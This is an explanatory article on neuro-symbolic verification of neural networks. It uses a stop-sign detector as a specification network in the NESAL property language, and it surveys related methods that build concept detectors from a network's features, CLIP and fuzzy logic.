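# Neuro-symbolic verification of autonomous agents: using neural networks to specify properties such as stopping at a stop sign

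## What it means to verify a neural network, and why stop signs are hard to specify

Neuro-symbolic verification is a way of proving that a neural network obeys a rule when part of the rule has no mathematical definition. The usual example is the rule that a car driven by a neural network must slow down when a stop sign appears. Xie, Kersting and Neider introduced the method in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) as an extension of formal verification, the field of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement, called a property or specification.

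*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces formal verification to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. Chip designers now use automated proof routinely. Verifying neural networks is a much more recent practice, and it starts from the fact that a network computes its output by arithmetic.

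### Networks as functions

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns another list. For a camera image, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels. For a network that steers a car, the outputs might be one score for each driving command, and the car carries out the command with the highest score.

Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input and one output:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ 2x + 1)$$

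For $x = 3$, the inner sum and the output are both 7. For $x = -2$, the inner sum is −3 and the output is 0. The outer operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a ReLU to each result. A deep network is a stack of such layers, and training sets the weights.

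Even a tiny network can be hard to read. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives one with two inputs and three ReLU units, which comes to this (writing $r$ for ReLU):

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.24\,r(0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2) + 0.84\,r(-0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2) + 0.97\,r(1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2) + 0.07$$

Bollig lists three of the network's outputs: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). On these pairs, the network appears to return the larger of its two inputs, with a small error, but the three tests don't rule out failures on other inputs. At (−5, −3), all three units output zero, so the network returns 0.07 instead of a value near −3.

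Testing has the same weakness with images, on a far larger scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual competition for verification tools, which includes networks that recognise traffic signs. The smallest of these networks takes colour images of 30 by 30 pixels, or 2,700 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 6,500 digits. A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so a guarantee for every image has to come from reasoning about the function the network computes.

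### Preconditions, postconditions and robustness

Most tools accept properties of a single shape, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write as

$$\text{for all } x:\quad P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

The precondition $P$ defines which inputs the property covers. The postcondition $Q$ must hold for the network's output on those inputs. A counterexample is an input for which $P$ is true and $Q$ is false.

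For Bollig's network, the postcondition that the output lies within 1 of the larger input is false without a precondition, and (−5, −3) is a counterexample. The property becomes true if the precondition requires both inputs to lie between 0 and 10, and the proof is short. On that square, the first unit never receives a negative number, so its ReLU has no effect. Each of the other two units is either on (passing its value through) or off (giving zero). Once those two choices are fixed, the network is linear and so is its error, which must therefore be largest at a corner of the region where the choices apply. Checking these corners is enough to prove the property for the infinitely many inputs in the square. The worst corner is (10, 0), where the output is 10.853, which is within 1 of the larger input.

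The property that researchers study most is adversarial robustness: small changes to an input should not change the network's answer. Fix one input $x^*$, say a photograph, choose a measure of distance $d$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, and require, as Xie and colleagues put it, that for all inputs $x$

$$d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ implies }\ f(x^*) = f(x)$$

In Albarghouthi's version, each pixel is a number from 0 to 1, and the precondition covers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. An image that breaks the property is called an adversarial example. As a practical example, Albarghouthi cites research in which slight vandalism to a stop sign made a vehicle miss it.

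Robustness is popular partly because it is convenient to specify. The formula compares two outputs of the same network, so it works for any classifier, and nobody has to define what the photograph shows.

Properties can also describe the real world if the network's inputs are already meaningful quantities. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five measurements, including distances, angles and speeds. One property covers the case where an intruding aircraft is far away and slow. In Albarghouthi's account, this means that the distance is at least 55,947 feet, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. Because "far away" is a threshold on a single input, the condition is easy to write down, though choosing the right thresholds requires knowledge of aircraft.

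### Two ways to prove a property

One family of methods translates the network and the property into a single logical formula, the verification condition, which is true for all inputs exactly when the property holds. A solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a formula, then searches for an input that makes the condition false. If there is none, the property is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns a specific image on which the network fails.

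Such a solver does the on-or-off reasoning above on a larger scale. Two undecided units give at most four combinations, but an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and 2 to the power of 300 combinations are far too many to enumerate. Solvers avoid checking each one by ruling out large blocks of combinations at once, but in the worst case the running time of every known exact method still grows exponentially.

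The other family, abstract interpretation, avoids the case split by passing a whole set of inputs through the layers at once. In the simplest form, the sets are intervals. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that computes $2x_1 + x_2$ and applies a ReLU. If $x_1$ lies in [0, 1] and $x_2$ in [2, 3], the sum lies between 2·0 + 2 = 2 and 2·1 + 3 = 5, and the ReLU leaves this interval unchanged. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

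Interval analysis over-approximates, which means the set it computes contains every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. In Bollig's network, with both inputs in [0, 10], the three units give at most 5.3, 11.3 and 10.3, and their weighted sum gives an upper bound of about 20.8 on the output. The true maximum is 10.853. The bound is loose because the second unit reaches 11.3 only when $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ is 10, while the third reaches its peak only in the opposite case, and separate intervals don't capture that the two can't happen together. Interval analysis can therefore prove that the output never exceeds 21, but not that it never exceeds 11, although both are true. More elaborate shapes than boxes preserve some of the relations between units and give tighter bounds, but they require more computation.

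Two words describe the difference between the families. In the definitions of *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a verification method is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property to be true. Over-approximation is sound, because a postcondition that holds for too large a set of outputs holds for the real ones. It is incomplete: as *FAME* (2026) explains, loose bounds can end in a "don't know" about a property that in fact holds. Solver-based methods are both sound and complete for ReLU networks, if they have enough time. (For smoother units, such as the sigmoid, the formula itself has to approximate, and completeness goes.)

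A solver working on an exact formula returns real counterexamples. When an over-approximation appears to break the property, the reported counterexample may be spurious, meaning that the actual network behaves correctly on that input, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) points out. This is easy to check by running the network on the input.

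The two families have largely merged in current tools. A tool first propagates bounds. If the bounds are too loose to decide the question, it splits the problem, for instance into the case where some ReLU is on and the case where it is off, and tries again on each part. This method is called branch and bound, and the best performers in the 2026 competition all used it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

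The verifiers called "sound" here are sound in theory. Their proofs usually concern exact real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* exploits the differences between a full-precision network and its deployed form to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs, which the competition organisers take seriously enough to deduct 150 points for a wrong answer, while they award 10 for a right one.

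### Why the stop sign does not fit

The traffic-sign tasks in that competition are narrower than the driving rule they resemble. They use three networks trained on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes. For each network, the benchmark's organisers picked three photographs and five radii, which makes 45 tasks. Each task is to determine whether the predicted class can change within the given radius of the given photograph. A proof therefore covers only one photograph and its near-copies. A picture of the same sign taken the next morning from another lane would almost certainly fall outside all of the proofs. The tasks also cover only the label that a classifier assigns, not what a car would do in response.

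The driving rule asks for much more:

> for all images $x$: if $x$ shows a stop sign, then $f(x)$ = "decelerate"

The postcondition is easy to specify because it only compares the scores of the driving commands, but the precondition is hard. The ACAS Xu engineers had an input for distance, whereas a camera provides only thousands of brightness values, so "stop sign" would have to be defined as a condition on those values.

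A first attempt to define a stop sign by its pixels might require at least 200 pixels with a high red value and low green and blue values. A brick wall or a row of brake lights satisfies that definition, while a real sign at dusk may not. Also requiring an eight-sided outline helps, unless the sign is tilted or half hidden by a branch. According to Xie and colleagues, a full definition would have to capture the position, shape, angle and colour of all possible stop signs, among other features. Shade, faded colour and lighting also make road signs hard for both people and models to recognise, according to the traffic-sign benchmark paper.

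Xie and colleagues add that if such a definition were possible, machine learning would not be necessary in the first place, because the definition would already be a stop-sign detector. The precondition is a formula over pixel values, so anyone who has it can put in the values from a photograph and check whether the formula is true. In other domains, a specification is often far easier to write than the program it describes. For example, "the list is in ascending order" is a good requirement for a sorting program, but it gives no hint of how to sort.

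Others have reached this conclusion about different objects. *CAMUS* (2019) argues that anyone who could determine the number and location of pedestrians in an image without error would already have solved the problem that verification was meant to address. Bollig makes the same argument about pictures of dogs. Xie and colleagues, who later added the example of the stop sign and its pixels, credit *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016). That paper asks how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and concludes that writing formal specifications for such components is "hard, even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test".

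In a sense, formulas over pixels for "there is a stop sign here" already exist. Every trained stop sign detector is one, a very long expression made of weighted sums and ReLUs that is right most of the time. But nobody can write such a formula by hand, or read one through and confirm that it means what it should.

Seshia and colleagues instead proposed stating requirements for the whole vehicle, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, without referring to any learned component. Proving that the vehicle meets such a requirement also requires modelling its surroundings, which they consider a separate challenge.

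Xie and colleagues keep the property at the level of the network. They train a second network, $g$, to recognise stop signs, and use its output in place of a definition of a stop sign, which nobody can write down. The rule becomes "if $g(x)$ = yes, then $f(x)$ = decelerate". Existing solvers can check this rule because it is a statement about the outputs of two networks.

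## Splitting the property into a detector and a controller

In Xie and colleagues' example, the controller $f$ takes a picture from the front camera and returns one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. The stop-sign detector $g$ takes the same picture and returns yes or no.

Xie and colleagues call the detector $g$ a specification network. It is trained for a single narrow task and serves in the property as a proxy for a concept. It does not drive the car and need not be installed in it. The controller $f$ is the network being verified.

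"Neuro-symbolic" usually describes systems in which a neural network handles perception and a symbolic program reasons about the results. Here the specification itself is neuro-symbolic, because it connects the outputs of trained networks with logical words such as "if" and "and".

### The form of a property

The notation for such properties is NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. Its layout comes from Hoare logic, a system from 1969 for reasoning about ordinary programs. A statement in Hoare logic has a condition before the program, the program itself, and a condition after it. For example, $\{x > 0\}\ y \leftarrow x + 1\ \{y > 1\}$ means that if $x$ is positive at the start, $y$ is greater than 1 at the end. In NESAL, the program in the middle is a list of networks to run:

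$$\{\varphi_{pre}(x_1, \dots, x_\ell)\}$$
$$y_1 \leftarrow h_1(x_1)\ \wedge\ \dots\ \wedge\ y_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x_\ell)$$
$$\{\varphi_{post}(x_1, \dots, x_\ell,\ y_1, \dots, y_\ell)\}$$

Each $h_i$ is either $f$ or one of the specification networks $g_1, \dots, g_k$. The arrow means "run this network on $x_i$ and store the result in $y_i$". The precondition may include only the inputs, while the postcondition may include both inputs and outputs. The property holds if, whenever the inputs satisfy the precondition, the inputs and computed outputs satisfy the postcondition.

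The stop-sign property then looks like this:

$$\{x_1 = x_2\}$$
$$y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1)\ \wedge\ y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2)$$
$$\{y_2 = \text{yes}\ \rightarrow\ y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}$$

In the original rule, the presence of a stop sign was the precondition. But a NESAL precondition cannot mention outputs, and "yes" is an output of $g$. The whole if-then rule therefore has to go in the postcondition, and the precondition only requires both networks to receive the same image.

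A camera with a single pixel shows why the constraint $x_1 = x_2$ matters. Let $x$ be the pixel's redness, from 0 to 1. Suppose $g$ outputs yes if $x$ is at least 0.6, and $f$ gives deceleration a score of $2x - 1$ and acceleration a score of 0, so it decelerates whenever $x$ is above 0.5. The property holds because $f$ decelerates on every image for which $g$ outputs yes. Without the constraint, the property would fail. A solver could pick 0.9 for the detector and 0.2 for the controller, and report a violation in which the stop sign is in one image and the car fails to brake on another.

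With real networks, "yes" and "decelerate" are shorthand for comparisons between scores. If $f$ outputs one score per command, "$y_1$ = decelerate" stands for three inequalities, each comparing the score for decelerate with the score for one of the other commands.

The if-then sentence is false only when $g$ outputs yes and $f$ outputs anything other than decelerate. When $g$ outputs no, any controller output is allowed. A car that brakes on every image therefore satisfies the property, so a useful specification would need other properties too. NESAL can express these because a property can use several specification networks. For instance, one could train another detector for clear roads and require that $f$ does not decelerate when that detector outputs yes and the stop-sign detector outputs no.

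### Running the same network twice

Nothing in the general form requires a specification network. Ordinary robustness fits it as well:

$$\{d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon\}\quad y^* \leftarrow f(x^*)\ \wedge\ y \leftarrow f(x)\quad \{y^* = y\}$$

Here $x^*$ is a fixed photograph, and $f$ runs once on the photograph and once on an altered copy. For the one-pixel controller with $x^* = 0.7$, the property holds at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because every value from 0.6 to 0.8 leads to deceleration. It fails at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, where 0.4 is a counterexample.

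Xie and colleagues express fairness in a similar way, by requiring that two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex, receive the same output. Both inputs can now vary, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs. A property that compares several runs is called a hyperproperty, and *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) gives robustness and fairness as examples.

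A sensible requirement can become far too strict when both inputs are allowed to vary. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows this for robustness. If any two images within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other must get the same answer, the network has to give every image the same answer, because a chain of small steps connects any image to any other. The one-pixel controller fails this requirement at the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Boetius and Leue describe two repairs: allowing the scores to change by a small amount, or giving the network an extra output for "not robust here".

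Properties with several networks or several runs did not fit the field's common file format when NESAL appeared. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 of the format assumed one network with one input and one output. Users got around this by merging their networks into a single file, but then the file they verified was no longer the one that ran in the product. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and state that two of them are equal. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in the new format. The tools could handle most of these, and used the old format when they met a construct they did not support.

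### What "stop sign" means after the split

The rule now fits on one line, and a solver can check it. An engineer can also read it and object, for example by asking whether the car should slow down for a sign that faces a side road.

In exchange, the weights of $g$ determine what "stop sign" means. The word "yes" is a label for human readers. Replacing $g$ with a yield-sign detector would change the requirement without changing the text of the property.

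Even changing the detector's threshold changes the property. Suppose the one-pixel detector outputs yes from 0.4 upwards instead of from 0.6. The same controller now violates the property at 0.45. A developer who retrains $g$ therefore has a new property and needs a new proof.

The choice of detector $g$ also determines how strict the test is. If one detector outputs yes only on images where a more sensitive detector does too, then every controller that passes with the more sensitive detector also passes with the less sensitive one. A detector that rarely outputs yes makes the property easy to prove, and one that never outputs yes makes it vacuously true.

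Not every network inside a property is this opaque. Boetius and Leue also use auxiliary networks to define what a property covers, but they construct them by hand instead of training them. One of their examples is the requirement that a certain output must not rise when a certain input rises. A small network takes any two inputs and puts the relevant values in order. Another subtracts the second output from the first, and the result is zero or more exactly when the pair obeys the rule. Both networks need only sums and ReLUs, because the larger of two numbers can be written as

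$$\max(a, b) = r(a - b) + b$$

If $a$ is larger, the right-hand side is $(a - b) + b = a$, and otherwise it is $0 + b = b$. A reader can check such a network completely. No comparable hand-built network exists for stop signs, because it would have to define a stop sign exactly in terms of pixels, and nobody has such a definition.

### Where specification networks come from

The method needs a suitable $g$, and Xie and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

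The simplest way to get a detector is to train one for the purpose. The researchers consider it crucial to use a different dataset from the one used for the controller $f$, to avoid systematic errors. Preferably, the two networks should also differ in architecture and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). If both networks learned from the same daytime photographs, both might miss the same stop signs at dusk, and the property would hold on those images even though the car doesn't stop.

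Detectors could also be shared through public repositories, which Xie and colleagues compare to standard datasets such as MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. Sharing would save each team the training and let several teams test their controllers against the same definition of a stop sign. Xie and colleagues mention Hugging Face, an existing platform for sharing trained models, and as a start they published the specification networks from their own experiments on GitHub. Those networks are demonstrations that could not serve as a standard for real cars, because they work on images of at most 28 by 28 pixels showing digits or German traffic signs. The competition's benchmarks are also on GitHub, but they supply networks for the tools to verify, whereas the repository Xie and colleagues have in mind would supply the concepts to verify them against.

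An official body could also provide the network, such as a regulator or a notified body, an organisation that a European government has designated to assess products. Xie and colleagues name Germany's TÜV, a group of inspection companies, as a candidate. Reference networks could guarantee minimum standards in safety-critical applications, and the inspectors could use them in testing and certification.

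Having an outside party choose $g$ also addresses the problem of strictness, because developers can no longer pick whichever detector makes the proof succeed. But if the reference network is published, developers could train $f$ to agree with it, and $f$ would then learn the reference network's mistakes.

Xie and colleagues suggest that official bodies might do this. The conference version of their paper describes the detector in one experiment as trained by an authority, but that authority is hypothetical because they trained both networks themselves.

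A detector from an outside source also has to work with the controller's images. NESAL allows networks with inputs of different sizes, as long as the precondition can relate them. If an official detector expects pictures half as wide and half as high, the precondition can require each of its pixels to be the average of four of the controller's pixels, which takes one linear equation per pixel and colour. Relating two cameras that see the road from different angles would be much harder, because the formula would have to describe how the scene changes between the two views.

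### What NESAL cannot express

NESAL formulas contain no quantifiers, the logical terms for "for all" and "there exists". The verifier adds a single "for all" in front of the whole formula. This excludes requirements of the form "for every image there exists another image such that...", for example that whenever a branch hides part of a sign, there is a slightly different viewpoint from which the detector finds it. If there are only a few options, a formula can list them with "or" instead of using "there exists", so "some command other than accelerate" becomes "left, right or decelerate". There are far too many possible images to list this way. The restriction is common in the field, and assertions in VNN-LIB 2.0 are also quantifier-free.

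The language also has no probabilities. It cannot express that $f$ decelerates on 99.9% of the images with a stop sign, because it cannot describe how often an image occurs. A specification network can limit a property to realistic images, but a single failure on those images still makes the property false. The result is the same for a controller that fails on one odd image and a controller that never brakes. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, likewise remark that NESAL provides no quantitative measure of violations.

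The stop-sign property also leaves out time, since it concerns only one image and one command. A longer property could list three images and require deceleration on each, but NESAL has no built-in way to require that the second image be the view that results from the first command. Xie and colleagues' abstract gives the example of a vehicle that "has to stop in front of a stop sign", but they formalise a weaker property, a command to decelerate.

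### How later surveys describe the method

*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022) briefly describes the approach as using networks as proxies for semantic properties, such as whether the perception network detects the stop sign and whether the controller network decides to decelerate. This makes both networks sound like proxies, but in Xie and colleagues' work only $g$ is a proxy, while $f$ is the controller being verified.

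The phrase "the perception network" also suggests a part of the car. NESAL would allow that reading, since $g$ can be any network, but the property would then only require the controller to brake whenever the car's own perception detects a stop sign. This is worth proving, and it could expose a controller that fails to brake for detected signs. But a car whose perception missed every sign would satisfy the property. An independent $g$ might detect signs that the car misses.

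Delvecchio and colleagues depart further from the original. They describe the specification network as a classifier that assesses compliance with the property and outputs "true" whenever the network under verification correctly identifies a class. In the classification task they refer to, $g$ receives only the image and determines whether it shows, say, the digit 2. The postcondition then compares that result with the output of $f$. Their description fits the hand-built network of Boetius and Leue much better, because that network evaluates the outputs of the network under verification. If $g$ worked that way, a trained network would determine whether the rule had been followed, whereas in NESAL the trained part only classifies the image and the rule itself is written in logic that people can read.

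## Detectors built from a network's own features or from a vision-language model

A standalone detector has to be trained separately, and it makes the solver's task harder because the solver must analyze two networks at once, starting from the pixels. The detector can be much smaller if it builds on the network being verified. The early layers of a deep network turn thousands of pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the last few layers compute the output from them. If the features already encode that the road bends right, a small classifier can extract this information.

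### A classifier on the late layers

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used such a classifier three years before NESAL appeared. They wanted to verify an Audi network that takes images from a car's camera and proposes the next waypoint and the car's orientation there. One property was that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. As with the stop sign, nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels.

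Write the network as $f(x) = t(e(x))$, where $e$ stands for the early layers and $t$ for the remaining ones. People first label a set of images according to whether the road bends right, and $e$ turns each image into features. A small classifier $h$ then learns to predict the labels from the features until it gets every training image right. The weights of $f$ stay fixed throughout. Finally, the solver looks for a list of features $n$ such that

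$$h(n) = \text{yes}\quad\text{and}\quad t(n)\ \text{is an unsafe output}$$

Leaving the early layers out of this formula makes it far smaller and is still sound. If the classifier outputs yes and the network steers hard left on some image $x$, then the features $n = e(x)$ satisfy the formula. So if the solver proves that the formula has no solution, no such image exists. This reasoning requires $h$ and $t$ to receive the same features, just as the stop-sign property in NESAL requires both networks to receive the same image.

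The reverse does not hold, because the solver may return features that no image produces. For example, suppose a network has two features, $a$ and $b$, and steers by $a - b$, where positive numbers mean right and anything at or below −0.5 counts as strongly left. The classifier outputs "bends right" when $a$ is at least 0.4. With no limits on the features, the solver can pick $a = 0.4$ and $b = 10$ and report that the network steers strongly left on a right bend. But if $a$ always lies between −0.1 and 0.6, and $b$ between 0 and 0.8, the lowest steering value on a right bend is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the network never steers strongly left there and the property holds.

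Abstract interpretation can compute such limits by passing the full range of possible pixel values through the early layers. Cheng and colleagues found that this always led to counterexamples, such as images without texture, that experts rejected as far from anything a car's camera would record. They instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each feature over the training images. The resulting proof covers only images whose features stay within those ranges, so the car needs a monitor that checks the features of every new image and raises a warning when one falls outside. If a new image gave the made-up network $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.95$, the network would steer strongly left on a right bend, and the monitor would raise a warning.

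The data for the Audi network came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Separate ranges for each feature were often too loose for a proof, so the researchers sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. With these limits, they conditionally proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road, and they suspected a limitation of the network itself. The failed proof alone does not confirm that suspicion, because a counterexample in the feature space may not correspond to a real image.

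The concept "there is traffic in the adjacent lane" failed at an earlier stage, because the attached classifier did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues explain this by the information bottleneck, the theory that a network mapping a large input to a small output discards information the output does not need. A car in the next lane may not affect the next waypoint, in which case the late layers need not retain information about it.

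A controller that never learned to react to stop signs may discard information about them before its late layers, and then no classifier attached there can detect them. The method could not be used on the controllers that most need checking, although the failure to train the classifier would at least be a warning.

### Concepts from captions

Cheng and colleagues' classifier needs labelled images for every new concept. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) avoid this labelling in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image fits a caption.

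CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, which in the version they used is a list of 512 numbers. Training on pairs of images and captions makes the two vectors of a matching pair point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(z, q) = \frac{z \cdot q}{\|z\|\,\|q\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

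A concept such as "metallic" then becomes a direction in this space. To find it, Mangal and colleagues insert the word into dozens of templates to make captions such as "a photo containing a metallic object", convert each caption to a vector with CLIP's text network, and average the vectors.

Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements, which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". One is that the network predicts a certain class. The other, written $\text{wheels} > \text{ears}$, is that the first concept is stronger in the image than the second, meaning that it has the higher cosine. "The image contains wheels" is shorthand for the statement that wheels is stronger than each of a set of other concepts, usually only those that should be absent. Comparing concepts avoids having to choose a threshold above which a concept counts as present.

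The language leaves open how to measure the strength of a concept. Mangal and colleagues note that a separate neural network could do it for each concept, which would amount to a free-standing detector. Using CLIP's own image network for this purpose would require the solver to reason about all of CLIP as well as the network under verification. They avoid this with a result from earlier research, that an affine map can translate the features of one vision network approximately into those of another. For features $n = e(x)$, the map is

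$$r(n) = Mn + d$$

where the matrix $M$ and the vector $d$ are chosen to bring $r(e(x))$ as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image, averaged over the training images. Once the map is in place, both the concepts and the prediction depend only on $n$. Mangal and colleagues prove that checking a Con_spec property on a set of images is equivalent to checking it on the features of those images, with only the last part of the network, the head, left to verify.

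For the network in their experiments, the head is a single linear layer, and the whole problem becomes linear. The cosine looks like an obstacle, because it divides by the length of the image vector, but that length is the same on both sides of a comparison. Suppose that wheels are the direction (1, 0), ears the direction (0, 1) and an image the vector (4, 3), which has length 5. The cosines are 4/5 and 3/5, and comparing 4 with 3 gives the same answer. To check that a predicted truck always has stronger wheels than ears, the solver looks for features within given limits for which "truck" has the highest class score and

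$$r(n) \cdot \left(\frac{q_{\text{ears}}}{\|q_{\text{ears}}\|} - \frac{q_{\text{wheels}}}{\|q_{\text{wheels}}\|}\right) \ge 0$$

### What the experiments on RIVAL-10 found

Mangal and colleagues applied this to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the test images correctly, and CLIP, choosing the best-fitting caption for each image, classified 98.79% correctly. On the test images, the affine map had an $R^2$ of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors.

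The researchers counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes, including wheels and metallic, and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 6 × 12 = 72 expected comparisons. The ten classes together give 522. Most of the truck comparisons held on a high share of the truck test images, except those involving "text". For the proofs, the researchers kept only the comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

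Each check took at most a few seconds, but the proofs mostly failed. Mangal and colleagues limited the features in three ways: to the ranges observed for all images that the network labelled as trucks, to the ranges for correctly labelled trucks only, and to 11 smaller boxes, each built from trucks that produced similar activation patterns in the network. For each rule, they computed the largest possible violation instead of stopping at the first counterexample. These maximum violations shrank as the regions got smaller. In two of the 11 boxes, no rule could be violated, but each of those boxes contained a single point, so the proof amounted to a test of one image.

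CLIP did no better when the researchers verified it as a classifier itself. They found counterexamples in every case, even when each of the 512 numbers could vary by only a quarter of a standard deviation around its average. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness. They often attribute the violations to noise in the regions, since a box around real features also contains many combinations that no photograph would produce.

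These rules also start from a decision and check whether the network made it for the right reasons, as in "if the network predicts a truck, wheels are stronger than ears", whereas the stop-sign property starts from a concept and requires a decision. Con_spec can express that form too, for instance "if the image contains ears, the prediction is not truck", but the published results only cover rules that check reasons.

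In this check, CLIP's text network provides the concept directions, but the image enters only through ResNet18's features. In one example, ResNet18 misclassified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly when given the photograph directly, but it also classified the image as a ship when given ResNet18's features through the map. An error in the early layers can therefore make the concept measurement wrong in the same way as the prediction.

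In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, a follow-up by most of the same researchers, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the comparison with CLIP to locate errors. If CLIP's answer changes when it receives the mapped features instead of the photograph, the error is probably in the early layers; otherwise, it is probably in the head. They attributed 61 of 145 ordinary mistakes to the early layers and 84 to the head. With images deliberately altered to fool the network, 93% of the errors came from the early layers, which a proof about the head does not cover.

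### From proofs to diagnosis

Later work with this map has moved away from proof. Hu and colleagues compare all pairs of the 18 concepts on groups of images and record how often each comparison holds. At run time, they flag a new image if its pattern resembles those of past errors more than those of past successes. This caught 68% of the images altered by one standard attack and wrongly flagged 21% of unaltered images. For ordinary misclassifications, the reported detection rates are at least 50% in every class but 16.3% overall, which is hard to reconcile. The test had only about 40 misclassified images. *CAFD* (2026) also maps a network's features into CLIP's space to detect faults.

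In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) return to logical definitions, but use them to explain individual predictions. They search for the smallest sets of concepts that suffice for a prediction when all others are erased from the features, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some images of deer, "forest" alone was sufficient, which suggests that the network relies on the background. A full check of $n$ concepts would require up to $2^n$ combinations. The researchers reduce this to a single run of the head by assuming that if erasing some concepts leaves the prediction unchanged, restoring one of them never changes it. They support this assumption with experiments. Because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, they also subtract the average from each.

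All of these methods depend on CLIP to detect what an image contains. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP gives higher scores to images that contain a concept than to images that don't, and found failure rates of 40–50%. A high score can come from the context, so a street corner might score high for "stop sign" without having one. Mangal and colleagues reduce this risk for the attributes of trucks and deer by restricting their proofs to comparisons that nearly always hold on the training images, but nobody in this line of work has done the same for stop signs.

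### Fuzzy rules over inner layers

In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) extract each concept from the inner layer that suits it best. Their example rule for pedestrian detectors is that a body part belongs to a person. If a detector's inner layers register a leg but its output contains no person there, it has probably missed a partly hidden pedestrian. They attached small models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to two large object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, without changing the detectors.

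The small models output a degree of confidence for each position in the image, and fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "if" to such degrees. In one version, if "body part" has the value $a$ and "person" the value $b$, the rule "if body part, then person" has the value

$$1 - a + ab$$

For a clear leg with little sign of a person, say $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, this gives 0.19. For the doubtful case $a = 0.55$ and $b = 0.45$, it gives about 0.70, whereas ordinary logic with a cut-off at 0.5 would count this case as a full violation.

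Schwalbe and colleagues call this verification, but they evaluate the rule on test images and propose it as a monitor during operation. No solver searches for images on which the rule fails. The monitor had some success. Given a random image with a serious miss and a random image without one, it gave the first a higher alarm score about 63% of the time for Mask R-CNN and 70% for EfficientDet, compared with 50% by chance. Fuzzy values improved on ordinary logic by only one to three percentage points.

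Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, applied the idea to stop signs with the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign". They search for small changes to an image that make the network break the rule. Such a search can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper of the same name, tested the approach on German traffic signs, including a version in which coloured rectangles pasted into the images revealed the class. Retraining on rule-breaking images helped networks unlearn this shortcut, usually slightly more than retraining on ordinary adversarial examples did. For example, a vision transformer reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is best) of 0.939 with rule-breaking images and 0.926 with ordinary adversarial examples. But retraining on rule-breaking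 images left it less resistant to ordinary attacks, with a score of 0.676 compared with 0.885.

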